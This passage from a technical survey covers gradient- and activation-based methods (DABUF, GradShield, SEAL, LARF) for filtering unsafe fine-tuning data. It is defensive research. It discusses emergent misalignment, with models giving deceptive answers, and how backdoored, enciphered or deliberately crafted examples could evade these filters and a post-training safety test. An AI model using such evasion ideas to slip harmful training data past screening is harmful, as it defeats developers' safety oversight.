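Normalising gradients matters because raw dot products give higher scores to examples with large gradients, and short responses tend to have those. When He and colleagues first used raw gradients, they selected mostly short sequences, and the selection made no intuitive sense. Li, Zhao and colleagues planted harmful examples in Alpaca data and tested how well several attribution methods could find them. On Llama-2, TracIn with raw dot products reached an AUPRC of 0.117, a normalised version reached 0.332, and LESS reached 0.591. LESS also performed well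 and consistently in most experiments in *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods.

### DABUF

Pan and colleagues built a filter from this score and named it DABUF, for "Data-Attribution-Based Unsafe Training Data Detection and Filtering".

A developer with an unscreened dataset has no target set, so DABUF uses a guard model to help build one. In the set of 41,800 pairs, the guard narrowed the search to fewer than 200 candidates, people checked them, and the confirmed unsafe examples became the target set. A guard that misses a third of the unsafe examples would be a poor filter, but it can still find enough of them to build the target set.

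DABUF then computes a gradient for every training example and every target. At two bytes per number, one full gradient of an 8-billion-weight model takes up 16 gigabytes, and 41,800 of them would take up about 670 terabytes. DABUF therefore projects each gradient down to 8,192 numbers, each a different random mixture of all the original entries. The whole set then takes up less than a gigabyte.

Random mixing roughly preserves the angles between gradients as long as every gradient is mixed the same way. The typical error in a cosine is about $1/\sqrt{8192}$, or 0.011, so a true cosine of 0.30 will come out around 0.29 to 0.31. That is accurate enough to separate strong matches from weak ones, but not to order near-ties.

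In the last step, DABUF averages the target gradients, computes the cosine similarity between each training example's gradient and that average, sorts the dataset by similarity, and removes the top $K$ examples, where the developer chooses $K$.

Attribution studies usually start from a model's output and look for the training examples responsible. Pan and colleagues do this when they search for gender bias, where the outputs are short and simple. For jailbreak data, they use confirmed unsafe training examples as targets instead, because a harmful answer mixes unsafe content with a lot of ordinary language, which makes attribution less accurate.

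### How neutral words dilute the target

Confirmed unsafe training examples also contain ordinary language. Suppose a target answer has two unsafe tokens and eight neutral ones, such as "the" and "then". If each unsafe token adds 1 to the first entry of a two-entry gradient and each neutral token adds 1 to the second, the target's gradient is (2, 8).

A harmless text of ten neutral tokens has the gradient (0, 10), and its cosine with the target is

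$$\frac{2\times 0+8\times 10}{\sqrt{2^2+8^2}\times 10}=\frac{80}{82.5}\approx 0.97$$

A purely unsafe example of two tokens has the gradient (2, 0), and its cosine with the target is only $4/(8.25\times 2)\approx 0.24$. The harmless text ranks far higher, so a filter that deletes from the top of the list would delete it before the unsafe example. In this simple model, that happens whenever neutral tokens outnumber unsafe ones in the target. Another unsafe example with the same mixture, (2, 8), would still rank first with a cosine of 1, but in a set where one pair in 430 is unsafe, many harmless texts could rank just below it.

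This problem is less severe with real gradients, because neutral words in different texts don't all push the weights in the same direction, and a word the model already predicts confidently has a gradient close to zero. But a real harmful answer may contain hundreds of neutral tokens instead of eight.

Other researchers report similar problems. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that searching with a single example biases attribution towards syntax, so the search finds texts with the target's structure more readily than texts with its meaning. They replace the example with a direction in the model's internal states that corresponds to a concept such as "evil". Coalson, in *IF-Guide*, reports that standard influence scores tend to flag common, non-toxic text.

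Pan and colleagues address dilution in a later version of their work, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (ICML 2026). They distinguish the critical tokens that make a text unsafe from the neutral tokens, such as stop words and benign facts, that only make it fluent. Their method, Denoised Representation Attribution (DRA), reduces the noise from neutral tokens before comparing a training example with the targets. The representation can be a gradient or a hidden state, the list of numbers a model holds internally at one point in the text.

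In the example above, perfect denoising would turn the target from (2, 8) into (2, 0). The purely unsafe example would then score 1 and the neutral text 0. Imperfect denoising would also help. If one neutral token survived, the target would be (2, 1), and the unsafe example would score 0.89 and the neutral text 0.45.

DRA denoises the training examples as well as the targets. If it denoised only the targets, an unsafe training example with the mixture (2, 8) would score only 0.24 against a clean target of (2, 0), because the example's neutral words lower the similarity. A long answer with a few dangerous lines would therefore rank well below a short, blunt one, although it may be just as harmful. Denoising both makes the example match the target again.

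### Subtracting the safe answers

He and colleagues had found a different way around the problem in 2024, using a second set of examples. They took ten harmful requests about illegal activities and paired each one with a harmful answer and with a safe one. From these they computed two average gradients, $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$, and scored each training example by

$$s(z)=\langle g(z),g_{\text{harm}}\rangle-\langle g(z),g_{\text{safe}}\rangle=\langle g(z),\,g_{\text{harm}}-g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$$

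The second form subtracts one average gradient from the other. Because both sets contain the same requests, this largely cancels what the averages share, such as topic and everyday vocabulary, and leaves the difference between complying and refusing. In the two-entry example, a refusal might have the gradient (−2, 8), with the same neutral part as the harmful answer but the opposite sign on the unsafe part. Subtracting it from the harmful answer's gradient leaves only the first entry. The table shows the scores of three candidates calculated each way, after scaling every gradient to length 1, as He and colleagues do.

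| Training example | Cosine with target (2, 8) | Cosine with clean target (2, 0) | Harmful minus safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text (0, 10) | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Purely unsafe (2, 0) | 0.24 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Unsafe and diluted (2, 8) | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The two-sided rule puts both unsafe examples above the neutral text without anyone having to decide which tokens are the critical ones.

He et al. tested how much the subtraction matters by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-ranked examples and, separately, on the 100 lowest-ranked. If the ranking is good, training on the top examples should produce a high attack success rate (ASR) and training on the bottom examples a low one.

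| Dataset | Rule | ASR, top 100 | ASR, bottom 100 | ASR, random 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Harmful anchors only | 46.6% | 53.1% | 13.0% |
| Alpaca | Harmful minus safe | 66.5% | 3.8% | 13.0% |
| Dolly | Harmful anchors only | 4.9% | 47.9% | 8.2% |
| Dolly | Harmful minus safe | 53.3% | 17.5% | 8.2% |

Using harmful anchors alone reversed the ranking of Dolly examples. A filter that deleted the top 100 would have removed examples that did less damage than random ones and kept some of the worst. He et al. suspect that one-sided similarity misses another factor that affects safety, but they don't identify it. The two-sided rule corrected the order on both datasets. However, its results on Dolly varied widely between training runs, and even its bottom 100 did more damage than a random selection, so a low score doesn't guarantee that an example is harmless.

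They also computed the gradients from only the first ten tokens of each response, which they found more informative than using the whole response. This fits the idea that refusal depends on a response's opening words. Using only the opening also discards most of the neutral text that would dilute the comparison. However, the filter will miss answers that begin innocently and turn harmful later.

All ten anchors were about illegal activities, while the 520 test requests covered various kinds of harm. Even so, after training on the top 100 examples from either dataset under the two-sided rule, the model complied with more than half of the test requests. He et al. guess that anchors from a single category work well because averaging the gradients of very different requests would make their shared direction less clear.

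### Scoring a million examples

The main obstacle to gradient screening on a large dataset is the computation and storage it needs. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass through the model to get the loss, then a backward pass, which works back from the loss to each weight and normally takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. SimpleLoRIF, which Reddy and colleagues introduced in 2026, cuts both the backward pass and the storage.

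The storage method comes from *LoRIF* (2026), a general attribution method, and relies on the structure of gradients in linear layers, which hold most of a language model's weights. Each linear layer multiplies an incoming list of numbers by a table of weights. For one token, the gradient of that table is an outer product, meaning that every entry of one list (the layer's input) is multiplied by every entry of another (how the loss responds to the layer's output). Two short lists therefore determine the whole gradient table, which may have millions of entries. SimpleLoRIF shrinks each list to 32 numbers by random projection before multiplying them, so it never builds the full table. Adding up the results over all tokens in the example gives a 32 × 32 table, or 1,024 numbers.

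A second compression replaces this small table with the single outer product $u v^{\top}$ that fits it best. Only $u$ and $v$ need storing, which takes 64 numbers per layer. The similarity of two examples is then

$$s(z,z')=\sum_{\text{layers}} (u\cdot u')\,(v\cdot v')$$

which equals the dot product of the two compressed tables, without the need to rebuild either.

SimpleLoRIF shortens the backward pass by using only the last four of the model's transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up the network. The backward pass starts at the output, so it can stop after four blocks. Reddy and colleagues report a 91.53% speedup from this. They chose four blocks based on a test with maths problems, which checked whether the questions a model had newly learned to answer lay close to its training examples. Four blocks gave an AUC of 0.684, where AUC is the chance that a random positive case outranks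 a random negative one and 0.5 is guessing. Two blocks gave 0.65, and six or eight added little over four. The test didn't check whether the last four blocks are also the right ones for safety.

SimpleLoRIF also drops the Hessian correction that LoRIF includes. Reddy and colleagues argue that a filter needs only a ranking, not calibrated estimates of influence. But the correction can also change the ranking, because it stretches some directions more than others. Only an experiment can show whether that change matters for filtering.

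With these savings, Reddy and colleagues processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3 in 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. They computed the gradients with Qwen 3 0.6B, which is smaller than any model they later trained on the data. Their targets were 43,469 unsafe responses from the public dataset SafeRLHF. Averaging the gradients of so many different kinds of harm could produce a direction that resembles none of them, so they grouped the targets into clusters and compared each training example with each cluster's average. They then removed the 20% of examples with the highest similarity and released the rest as SafeTulu. Models they trained on SafeTulu had lower attack success rates than models trained on the full dataset.

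The filter treated two similar-looking maths collections differently, removing 7.9% of the examples in one and 19.4% in the other. The language-model judge had removed about 15.5% of each. In the first collection, the examples the filter removed were more likely to contain a Python error message. Reddy and colleagues suggest that quick, direct answers may reinforce a habit of complying.

SimpleLoRIF has no safe anchors, however, which may lead it to remove safe examples. It removed 41.0% of the examples from WildGuard's training data and 39.4% of those from WildJailbreak, about twice its overall rate. In one of the removed WildJailbreak examples, the response to a request about sharing non-consensual pornography is a brief apology and a refusal. In an example it kept, the response refuses to help with dogfighting and suggests better ways to spend time with dogs. A layer's gradient depends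 on its input, which reflects the prompt, so a refusal's gradient can resemble an unsafe answer's because both respond to the same kind of request. The two-sided rule is meant to cancel this effect.

### The insecure-code test

Before filtering Tulu 3, Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could connect training data to harm on a different topic. They used emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025 after fine-tuning models to write code with security holes. Those models began to give malicious advice and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming.

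The test used 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. To build the target set, Reddy and colleagues asked the misaligned models general questions and kept only the answers that a Claude language model judged clearly misaligned. Each code example's score was its average gradient similarity to those answers. If the method works, insecure code should score higher than secure code, even though neither resembles the target answers.

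A randomly chosen insecure example outscored a randomly chosen secure one about 60% of the time in a Qwen model (AUC 0.604) and 87% of the time in a Mistral model (AUC 0.865). The Mistral result is impressive because the targets contained no code. But half of the examples in this test were insecure. In a dataset where insecure examples were rare, most of the highest-scoring examples could be harmless even with the same AUC.

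Reddy and colleagues computed these gradients after both models had trained on the insecure code. When they repeated the test with the original models, the AUC fell to 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral, no better than guessing. Someone filtering data before training has only the original model. The experiment therefore supports using gradient similarity to trace damage after training, but gives little support to using it to prevent emergent misalignment.

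### What the score depends on

The choice of reference model, which computes the gradients, can matter a great deal. When Reddy and colleagues used the misaligned Mistral model to compare the code with Qwen's harmful answers, the AUC was still 0.832. When they used the misaligned Qwen model and Mistral's answers, it dropped to 0.247, meaning insecure code usually scored lower than secure code. A filter using these scores would have tended to keep the insecure examples and delete the secure ones.

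A larger reference model isn't always better. Across original Qwen coding models, the AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion. By contrast, SafeTulu was filtered using a 0.6-billion-weight model that had never trained on bad data, and it still helped models from other families. Reddy and colleagues suggest that ordinary loss of refusals leaves a more general trace than the indirect link between bad code and bad advice. If they are right, a small reference model may be enough for jailbreak data but not for subtler problems.

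A developer can also get gradients from a more relevant model by first training on the unfiltered data, which is how TracIn gets its checkpoints. This requires an extra training run, and the filtering happens before the second run instead of the first. To avoid the extra run, He and colleagues took all their gradients at the start of training. This suits a model that will train only briefly, because its weights don't move far.

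The target set determines what kinds of harm the filter screens for. DABUF's targets all come from the top of a guard model's ranking, so they won't include kinds of unsafe examples that the guard consistently scores low. Gradient similarity may still find such examples if they affect the model in the same way as the targets, but this isn't guaranteed.

*LoRIF* reports a case where gradients found a training example that a comparison of texts missed. It describes a search of the training data of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, for examples that two gradient methods ranked first for many queries and that a text-similarity search did not retrieve. One was a prompt that asked for a hateful monologue, presented as fiction from an alternate reality. The response reasoned about safety, added a disclaimer and then wrote the monologue. This is only one example, and the search deliberately targeted cases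 where the methods disagreed. An example that ranks first for many different queries may also just have a gradient that resembles everything, which is the fault Coalson describes.

An attacker who can guess the reference model and the target set might also write unsafe examples whose gradients score low.

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, gives a broader reason for caution. It tested several attribution methods on a range of behaviours in OLMo models, and for most behaviours none did better than deleting documents at random. For instance, fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", but deleting the 10% of documents that the methods ranked highest didn't make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often. When data that cause emergent misalignment were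 mixed into benign data, a language-model judge was better than any other method at finding the harmful data.

Many of the behaviours in that study were general habits of an assistant, and training on a narrow part of the data reproduced most of them. If a model can learn a habit from almost any part of its data, removing one part will not prevent it from learning the habit. Filtering is more promising for openly unsafe examples, because a few dozen of them can do most of the damage. The loss of refusals caused by training on ordinary lists and sums may be closer to the assistant habits, since such examples occur throughout a typical fine-tuning set.

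## Screening by gradient effect on refusal and compliance

Gradient similarity finds training examples that resemble unsafe ones the developer has already collected. Other gradient methods estimate whether training on an example would make the model more or less likely to refuse a harmful request. These methods need hardly any collected data, and a single harmful question can be enough.

### GradSafe

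The idea began with *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which was designed to detect jailbreak prompts without training a guard model. It pairs a prompt with the one-word reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss for that reply. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful prompts, so learning to reply "Sure" to one would undo some of that training. Learning to reply "Sure" to a request for a cake recipe would not. Xie and colleagues therefore guessed that different harmful prompts would produce similar gradients, at least for some of the weights.

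To find the relevant weights, they cut the weight tables of Llama-2-7b-Chat into rows and columns, about 2.5 million slices in all. They used two unsafe prompts (one asked for fake news) and two safe ones (a cake recipe and a story about pets). For each slice, the average of the two unsafe gradients served as a reference. They kept a slice if the unsafe prompts' cosine with this reference exceeded the safe prompts' cosine by more than 1. A cosine can't be larger than 1, so this happens only where the safe gradients point away from the reference. About 12% of the rows and 3.5% of the columns passed, or roughly 200,000 slices. The score of a new prompt $u$ is its average cosine over this set $K$:

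$$s(u)=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\cos\big(\nabla_k\,\ell(u,\text{“Sure”}),\ \bar g_k\big)$$

where $\nabla_k$ is the part of the gradient that belongs to slice $k$ and $\bar g_k$ is the reference for that slice. GradSafe flags a prompt that scores above 0.25. The method depends on the model's safety training, and it stopped working when Xie and colleagues swapped in the version of Llama-2 that had none.

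GradSafe was also proposed for screening fine-tuning data, but it is not fully suited to this because it replaces each response with "Sure". The question about a neighbour's wi-fi gets the same score whether the response declines or gives a working method. Judged by the prompt alone, the request for a poem about rain looks harmless, even though the response declares the model perfectly obedient. In *DATE-LM*'s tests on training data, GradSafe ranked unsafe examples less accurately than Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard. Adding safe demonstrations to the data did not make it less accurate, which is expected of a detector that scores only prompts.

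### Leaving one example out

GradShield, the filter that Hu and colleagues built for fine-tuning providers, uses the actual response. It starts from an ideal measure of harm: how much safer would the model be if the developer had left this one example out? For an example $z$,

$$\mathrm{FIHS}^*(z)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Safety}(\theta_{\text{without }z})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Safety}(\theta_{\text{with }z})\big]$$

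FIHS stands for "Finetuning Implicit Harmfulness Score". The averages are over all randomness in training, such as data order. A positive value means the example makes the model less safe. Retraining without each example in turn takes too much compute, so Hu and colleagues approximate the score.

Suppose that training takes $n$ steps, with one example per step. A step on $z$ changes the weights by $-\eta\, g(\nabla\ell(z;\theta))$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is whatever the training algorithm does to a gradient before applying it. (The common algorithm Adam, for instance, rescales every entry.) If $S(\theta)$ is the safety score, the straight-line approximation gives the effect of that step on safety as

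$$-\eta\,\big\langle \nabla S(\theta),\ g(\nabla\ell(z;\theta))\big\rangle$$

Now compare two training runs that use the same data in the same order, except that one includes $z$ at some point. Until then the runs are identical. The step on $z$ then changes safety in only one of them, by the amount above. Afterwards both runs take the same steps again, but from weights that differ by an amount of order $\eta$. Each later step affects safety by an amount of order $\eta$, and this effect differs between the runs by only about $\eta^2$. There are at most $n$ such steps, so

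$$\mathrm{FIHS}^*(z)=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big\langle g(\nabla\ell(z;\theta)),\ \nabla S(\theta)\big\rangle+O(n\eta^2)$$

where the average is over the weights that the model passes through during training. The minus sign has gone because the ideal score subtracts the run with $z$ from the run without it.

Hu and colleagues assume that $S$ is differentiable, that $g$ has a fixed upper bound, and that the learning rate is small and constant. They also rely on an unlisted assumption that the gradients change smoothly as the weights change. Without it, the later steps could each differ by order $\eta$ and together outweigh the main term.

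Relative to the main term, the error grows with $n\eta$, a rough measure of how far the weights move during training. Hu and colleagues' main experiments use 1,100 examples, three epochs (passes over the data) and batches of eight, which gives about 410 steps. With a learning rate of 0.0001, $n\eta$ is about 0.04. This small value doesn't establish that the error is small, because the $O$ term also includes a constant that depends on how sharply the loss and the safety score curve, and Hu and colleagues don't estimate it.

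The score they actually compute is simpler still:

$$\mathrm{FIHS}(z)=\big\langle g(\nabla\ell(z;\theta_0)),\ \nabla S(\theta_0)\big\rangle$$

It uses only the initial weights $\theta_0$, and it measures $S$ on one harmful prompt, the probe, instead of a whole benchmark.

For filtering, scoring examples at the initial weights has an advantage over the ideal measure. Suppose a customer plants 100 harmful examples when ten would have been enough. Leaving out any one of them makes almost no difference, because the other 99 still undo the model's refusals, so every harmful example has an ideal score close to zero. At the initial weights, the model is still safe and each harmful example pushes it towards complying, so each one scores high.

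### A case with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights and is trained with a learning rate of 0.01 and an algorithm that applies gradients unchanged. The gradient of its safety score is (2, 1), so increasing either weight raises the score.

| Training example | Gradient of its loss | Change in the weights | Score | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working method for forging a prescription | (3, 1) | (−0.03, −0.01) | 7 | −0.07 |
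| Refusal of the same request | (−2, −1) | (0.02, 0.01) | −5 | +0.05 |
| Summary of a chat between friends | (1, −2) | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0 | 0 |

A high positive score marks an example to remove, though the sign is easy to misread. The safety gradient points in the direction that increases safety, while training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. The first example's gradient agrees with the safety gradient, so training on it moves the weights in a less safe direction.

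### "I" and "Sure"

An attack success rate (ASR) comes from counting verdicts on finished answers, so it has no gradient. Hu and colleagues replace it with a stand-in that they read off at the first word of the response to the probe:

$$S=\mathrm{logit}(\text{“I”})-\mathrm{logit}(\text{“Sure”})$$

A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so $S=5$ means that "I" is about 148 times as probable as "Sure". "I" usually begins a refusal such as "I cannot".

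Before fine-tuning, "I" was the most probable first token for every harmful test prompt in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and for about 85% of them in Qwen2.5-7B. During fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples, "Sure" replaced "I" as the most probable first token within 10 to 25 steps. The stand-in began to fall at about the time the attack success rate began to rise.

The formula also connects GradShield to older methods. Because the loss is a negative log-probability, a probe $x$ gives

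$$\nabla S=\nabla\ell(x,\text{“Sure”})-\nabla\ell(x,\text{“I”})$$

GradShield applies the harmful-minus-safe rule of He and colleagues to one request instead of ten and uses one-word answers instead of written ones, so the developer needs one harmful question and no harmful answers. If the model is almost certain to begin with "I", the gradient for "I" nearly vanishes, leaving the gradient for "Sure", which GradSafe also computes. GradSafe compares this gradient with that of another prompt followed by "Sure", whereas GradShield compares it with that of the real training pair.

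Hu and colleagues tested whether a single probe question is enough by scoring 500 examples, 100 from each of five datasets, with ten different probes. The scores from a single probe had a correlation of 0.92 with the average from the other nine. Some of that agreement must come from the choice of datasets, because two were harmless and three harmful, and any probe that separates the two groups will produce a high correlation. It is less certain that different probes rank examples similarly within a single dataset.

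GradShield uses the dot product rather than the cosine because, in its derivation, an example that moves the weights further does more damage. However, raw dot products tend to favour short responses, and *DATE-LM* found cosines more reliable for detecting unsafe data. Adam's rescaling may reduce this length bias for GradShield.

Scoring a dataset takes about as long as one epoch of fine-tuning, because each example needs its own backward pass. This adds about 25% to the training time of a four-epoch job. Storage is not a problem because the program can discard each gradient after computing the dot product. The full GradShield procedure takes longer because it first fine-tunes on all the data. It scores the examples, searches for a cutoff and trains again only if the resulting model fails a safety test. But scoring requires only the initial model, so a developer who wants to filter before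 any training can compute the scores first.

### SEAL

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, use a set of safe examples where GradShield uses a harmful question. SEAL gives every training example a weight and looks for the weights that would produce a model that fits the safe examples well:

$$\min_{\omega}\ \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell\big(\theta^*(\omega);z^i_{\text{safe}}\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\omega)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i(\omega)\,\ell(\theta;z^i)$$

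Here $\sigma_i(\omega)$ is the weight of example $i$, and $\omega$ is the list of adjustable numbers that determine the weights. The right-hand side describes training a model on the weighted data, and the left-hand side evaluates that model on the safe data. This is called a bilevel problem because one minimisation is nested inside another.

Solving this problem exactly would mean training a model to completion for every small change in the example weights. SEAL instead trains two copies of the model in parallel and adjusts the example weights during training. One copy learns from the safe data and the weighted fine-tuning set, and the other learns from the weighted set alone. If an answer about forging prescriptions has a loss of 2.0 in the first copy and 1.2 in the second, learning the safe data has made that answer harder to fit, so SEAL lowers its weight. A chat summary with a loss of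 0.9 in both copies keeps the same weight. After training, the developer ranks the examples by weight and keeps the highest-ranked ones (80% in the main experiments).

The gap between the two losses is again an indirect comparison of gradients. By the one-step formula, a step on a safe example raises the loss of $z$ when their gradients point in opposing directions. Unlike GradShield, SEAL makes this comparison throughout training, as the weights change.

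To save computation, Shen and colleagues dropped the second copy of the model in their experiments, assuming that a large model could fit every example almost perfectly. This makes SEAL harder to judge, because the method then lowers an example's weight based only on the first copy's loss. Harmless examples that are hard to fit, such as those on unusual subjects, would also lose weight.

The other problem is that the safe examples came from the same source as the good examples in the fine-tuning set. The fine-tuning set combined 90,000 instructions from SlimOrca, a public collection, with 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges from Anthropic's adversarial testing. The safe set was another 112,000 examples from SlimOrca. A ranking by writing style would therefore have separated the good examples from the bad ones as well as a ranking by safety. When the safe examples came from Alpaca and the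 fine-tuning data were all harmless, SEAL had only a slight advantage over random selection.

Learning the ranking took 14 hours with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and 20 hours with a 3.8-billion one, compared with 16 hours for ordinary fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model that Shen and colleagues wanted to train. The rankings carried over to that larger model. Keeping the top 80% improved safety more than keeping a random 80%, though a random 20% did as well as the top 20%. A developer can reuse a ranking for every later model trained on the same dataset.

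Later work keeps the two-level objective but changes the data or the unit of selection. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) applies it to medical data, using answers that are safe for patients as the safe set. *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) argues that lowering the weight of a whole question-response pair because of a bad response also loses the question, and proposes generating several new responses and weighting each one separately. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) selects individual tokens, so that the useful parts of a partly harmful example can stay. On a harmless-looking mixture that included identity-shift data, it reports better safety and task performance than selecting whole examples.

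A developer with neither a harmful question nor safe data could still screen examples by the size of their gradients. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) discards examples with very high or very low loss, then trains on those whose gradients are closest to the median size. This should catch the kind of outliers that Guan and colleagues used to weaken refusal. But gradient size doesn't measure direction, so the method will drop some demanding, harmless examples and keep any unsafe example whose gradient is of average size.

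### Other first words

GradShield's stand-in depends on two words, so an attacker could try to evade it by beginning harmful answers with "I". Hu and colleagues tested this by adding "I can help with this." to the start of every harmful response, and their filter still removed enough of them to keep the model safe. Training on these responses also raised the logit of "Sure", although the added phrase didn't contain that word. The model seems to learn a general readiness to comply, and the higher logit is one sign of it.

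That test covers only one alternative opening, which is compliant. An answer that begins by declining and then gives the instructions anyway would be a harder case. *When Safety Routing Breaks* offers some evidence that a refusal's first words don't always determine what follows. After fine-tuning two safety-trained versions of Llama 3.1 on 100 Alpaca examples, the researchers forced the models to begin their answers with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". The attack success rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% for one model, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% for the other. Much of the damage to the second model therefore affected what came after the opening, which a score based on the first word doesn't measure directly.

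The words also need checking for each model. Qwen's 85% shows that "I" isn't universal even among models that refuse in English, and a model that writes out its reasoning before answering would need the measurement at a later position. *When Safety Routing Breaks* uses a broader measure in its analysis, the highest logit among a set of refusal words minus the highest among a set of compliance words. A filter could use the same measure with almost no extra computation.

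### What the starting weights leave out

The chat summary in the two-weight example scored 0. Suppose that after some training its gradient changes from (1, −2) to (1, −1). Its dot product with the safety gradient is now 1, so each further step on it makes the model slightly less safe. The main term of the derivation would include this effect, because it averages over all the weights the model passes through during training, but the practical score uses only the initial weights and so misses it.

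Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that this happens systematically. They assume that safety depends on a few sensitive directions in weight space, that the fine-tuning gradient initially has little component along them, and that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends the training path towards them. Under these assumptions, they prove that early in training, movement along the sensitive directions grows at least with the square of training time, and the loss of safety grows at least with its fourth power. At the fourth-power rate, doubling the training time multiplies the loss of safety by sixteen. They list gradient filtering among the defences that address only the starting point.

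Their experiments support the first assumption. They did not measure the bending because doing so takes too much computation, so how much it matters in real models is still unknown.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* comes closer to a direct test. It ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of openly harmful data, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 that matched least. The ASR rose from 6.2% to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples, so choosing by gradient helped, but the selected examples still made the model much less safe.

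GradShield would not necessarily fail in the same way. The ranking used harmful data alone, and He and colleagues had already found that such a one-sided ranking puts damaging examples at the bottom. The training also updated all the model's weights. With LoRA, which GradShield's experiments used, 100 random Alpaca examples left the ASR at 2.4%. But Hu and colleagues counted Alpaca among their harmless datasets, so their results give little evidence about whether GradShield can find the Alpaca examples that weaken refusal. GradShield did score identity-shift data above the harmless sets, which OpenAI's moderation scores could not do.

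The starting model must also be safe. When Hu and colleagues computed GradShield's scores with models that had already trained on harmful data, they no longer separated harmful from harmless examples. A provider whose customer fine-tunes in several rounds should therefore keep computing the scores with the original model. Reddy and colleagues found the opposite for emergent misalignment, where only the damaged models' gradients connected insecure code to harmful answers.

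### Backdoors and ciphers

Hu and colleagues exclude attacks designed to fool the safety test run after training. This exclusion matters because GradShield filters nothing if the first fine-tuned model passes that test. A model with a backdoor would pass, and the provider would release it without scoring any examples.

The score might still work on such data if the provider computed it for every upload, though Hu and colleagues did not test this. Adding three magic words to a harmful prompt leaves most of the prompt unchanged, so training on a compliant answer to it probably still pushes the initial model towards "Sure". The refusals that the attacker mixes in would score low, but they wouldn't hide the compliant examples, since each example gets its own score.

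Enciphered examples look harder to catch. The initial model can't decode the text, so the gradient of an encoded harmful answer mainly reflects learning to produce the encoded characters and has little to do with how the model answers plain-English questions. The answer becomes harmful only after the model has learned the cipher from other examples. Scoring each example separately at the starting weights misses this interaction.

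## Screening with activations and probes

Activations are the values a language model computes as it processes text. At every token, each layer produces a hidden state, which reflects that token and everything before it. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers. A detector can run a training example through the model, keep the hidden state from one layer, and compare it with the hidden states of known unsafe examples.

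Comparing activations takes roughly two thirds less computation than comparing gradients because it needs no backward pass. It also needs less storage, since a hidden state takes up only about 8 kilobytes. Both methods need a reference set and access to a model's weights.

He et al. (2024) used activations to select Alpaca examples, and fine-tuning on them raised Llama-2's attack success rate (ASR) to 71%. Later papers mostly look for better layers to read activations from and better ways to compare those activations.

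### LARF

LARF, the filter from *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, first finds the layer that most affects refusal. Li and colleagues generated 110 harmless requests that sound dangerous, with phrases such as "kill time". A safety-trained model wrongly refuses some of these, and a small change to its weights can reverse its decision on many of them.

They multiplied the weights of one layer by 1.1 and counted the refusals, then multiplied the original weights by 0.9 and counted again. They did the same with 1.2 and 0.8, and repeated the test for every layer from the 11th onwards. The sensitivity of layer $l$ is

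$$k_l=\max_{\alpha\in\{0.1,\,0.2\}}\frac{c_l^{+}(\alpha)-c_l^{-}(\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

where $c_l^{+}$ and $c_l^{-}$ are the refusal counts with the layer strengthened and weakened by the fraction $\alpha$. Layer 13 of Llama 3 scored highest, at 370. That corresponds to a difference of 37 refusals at 10% scaling, or 74 at 20%. The most sensitive layer was also the 13th in Llama 3.1, and the 18th in Qwen2.5.

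The reference set contains 100 harmful requests, five from each of 20 categories, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. LARF takes the hidden state at the last token of every pair and averages the unsafe and safe ones separately. A training example $z$ with hidden state $r(z)$ then gets the score

$$s(z)=\cos\big(r(z),\bar r_{\text{unsafe}}\big)-\cos\big(r(z),\bar r_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

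This is the harmful-minus-safe rule again, applied to activations. As with gradients, using only the unsafe references made the ranking worse.

Li and colleagues tested the ranking by training models on the 1,000 highest-scoring and the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4, a set of requests about malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation.

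| Model and dataset | Before training | Random 1,000 | Top 1,000 | Bottom 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 11.25% | 25.00% | 52.00% | 0.75% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 11.25% | 55.25% | 79.25% | 7.50% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 13.25% | 22.50% | 49.50% | 0.25% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 13.25% | 54.00% | 84.00% | 3.75% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.25% | 27.50% | 44.50% | 0.25% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.25% | 50.50% | 83.75% | 9.50% |

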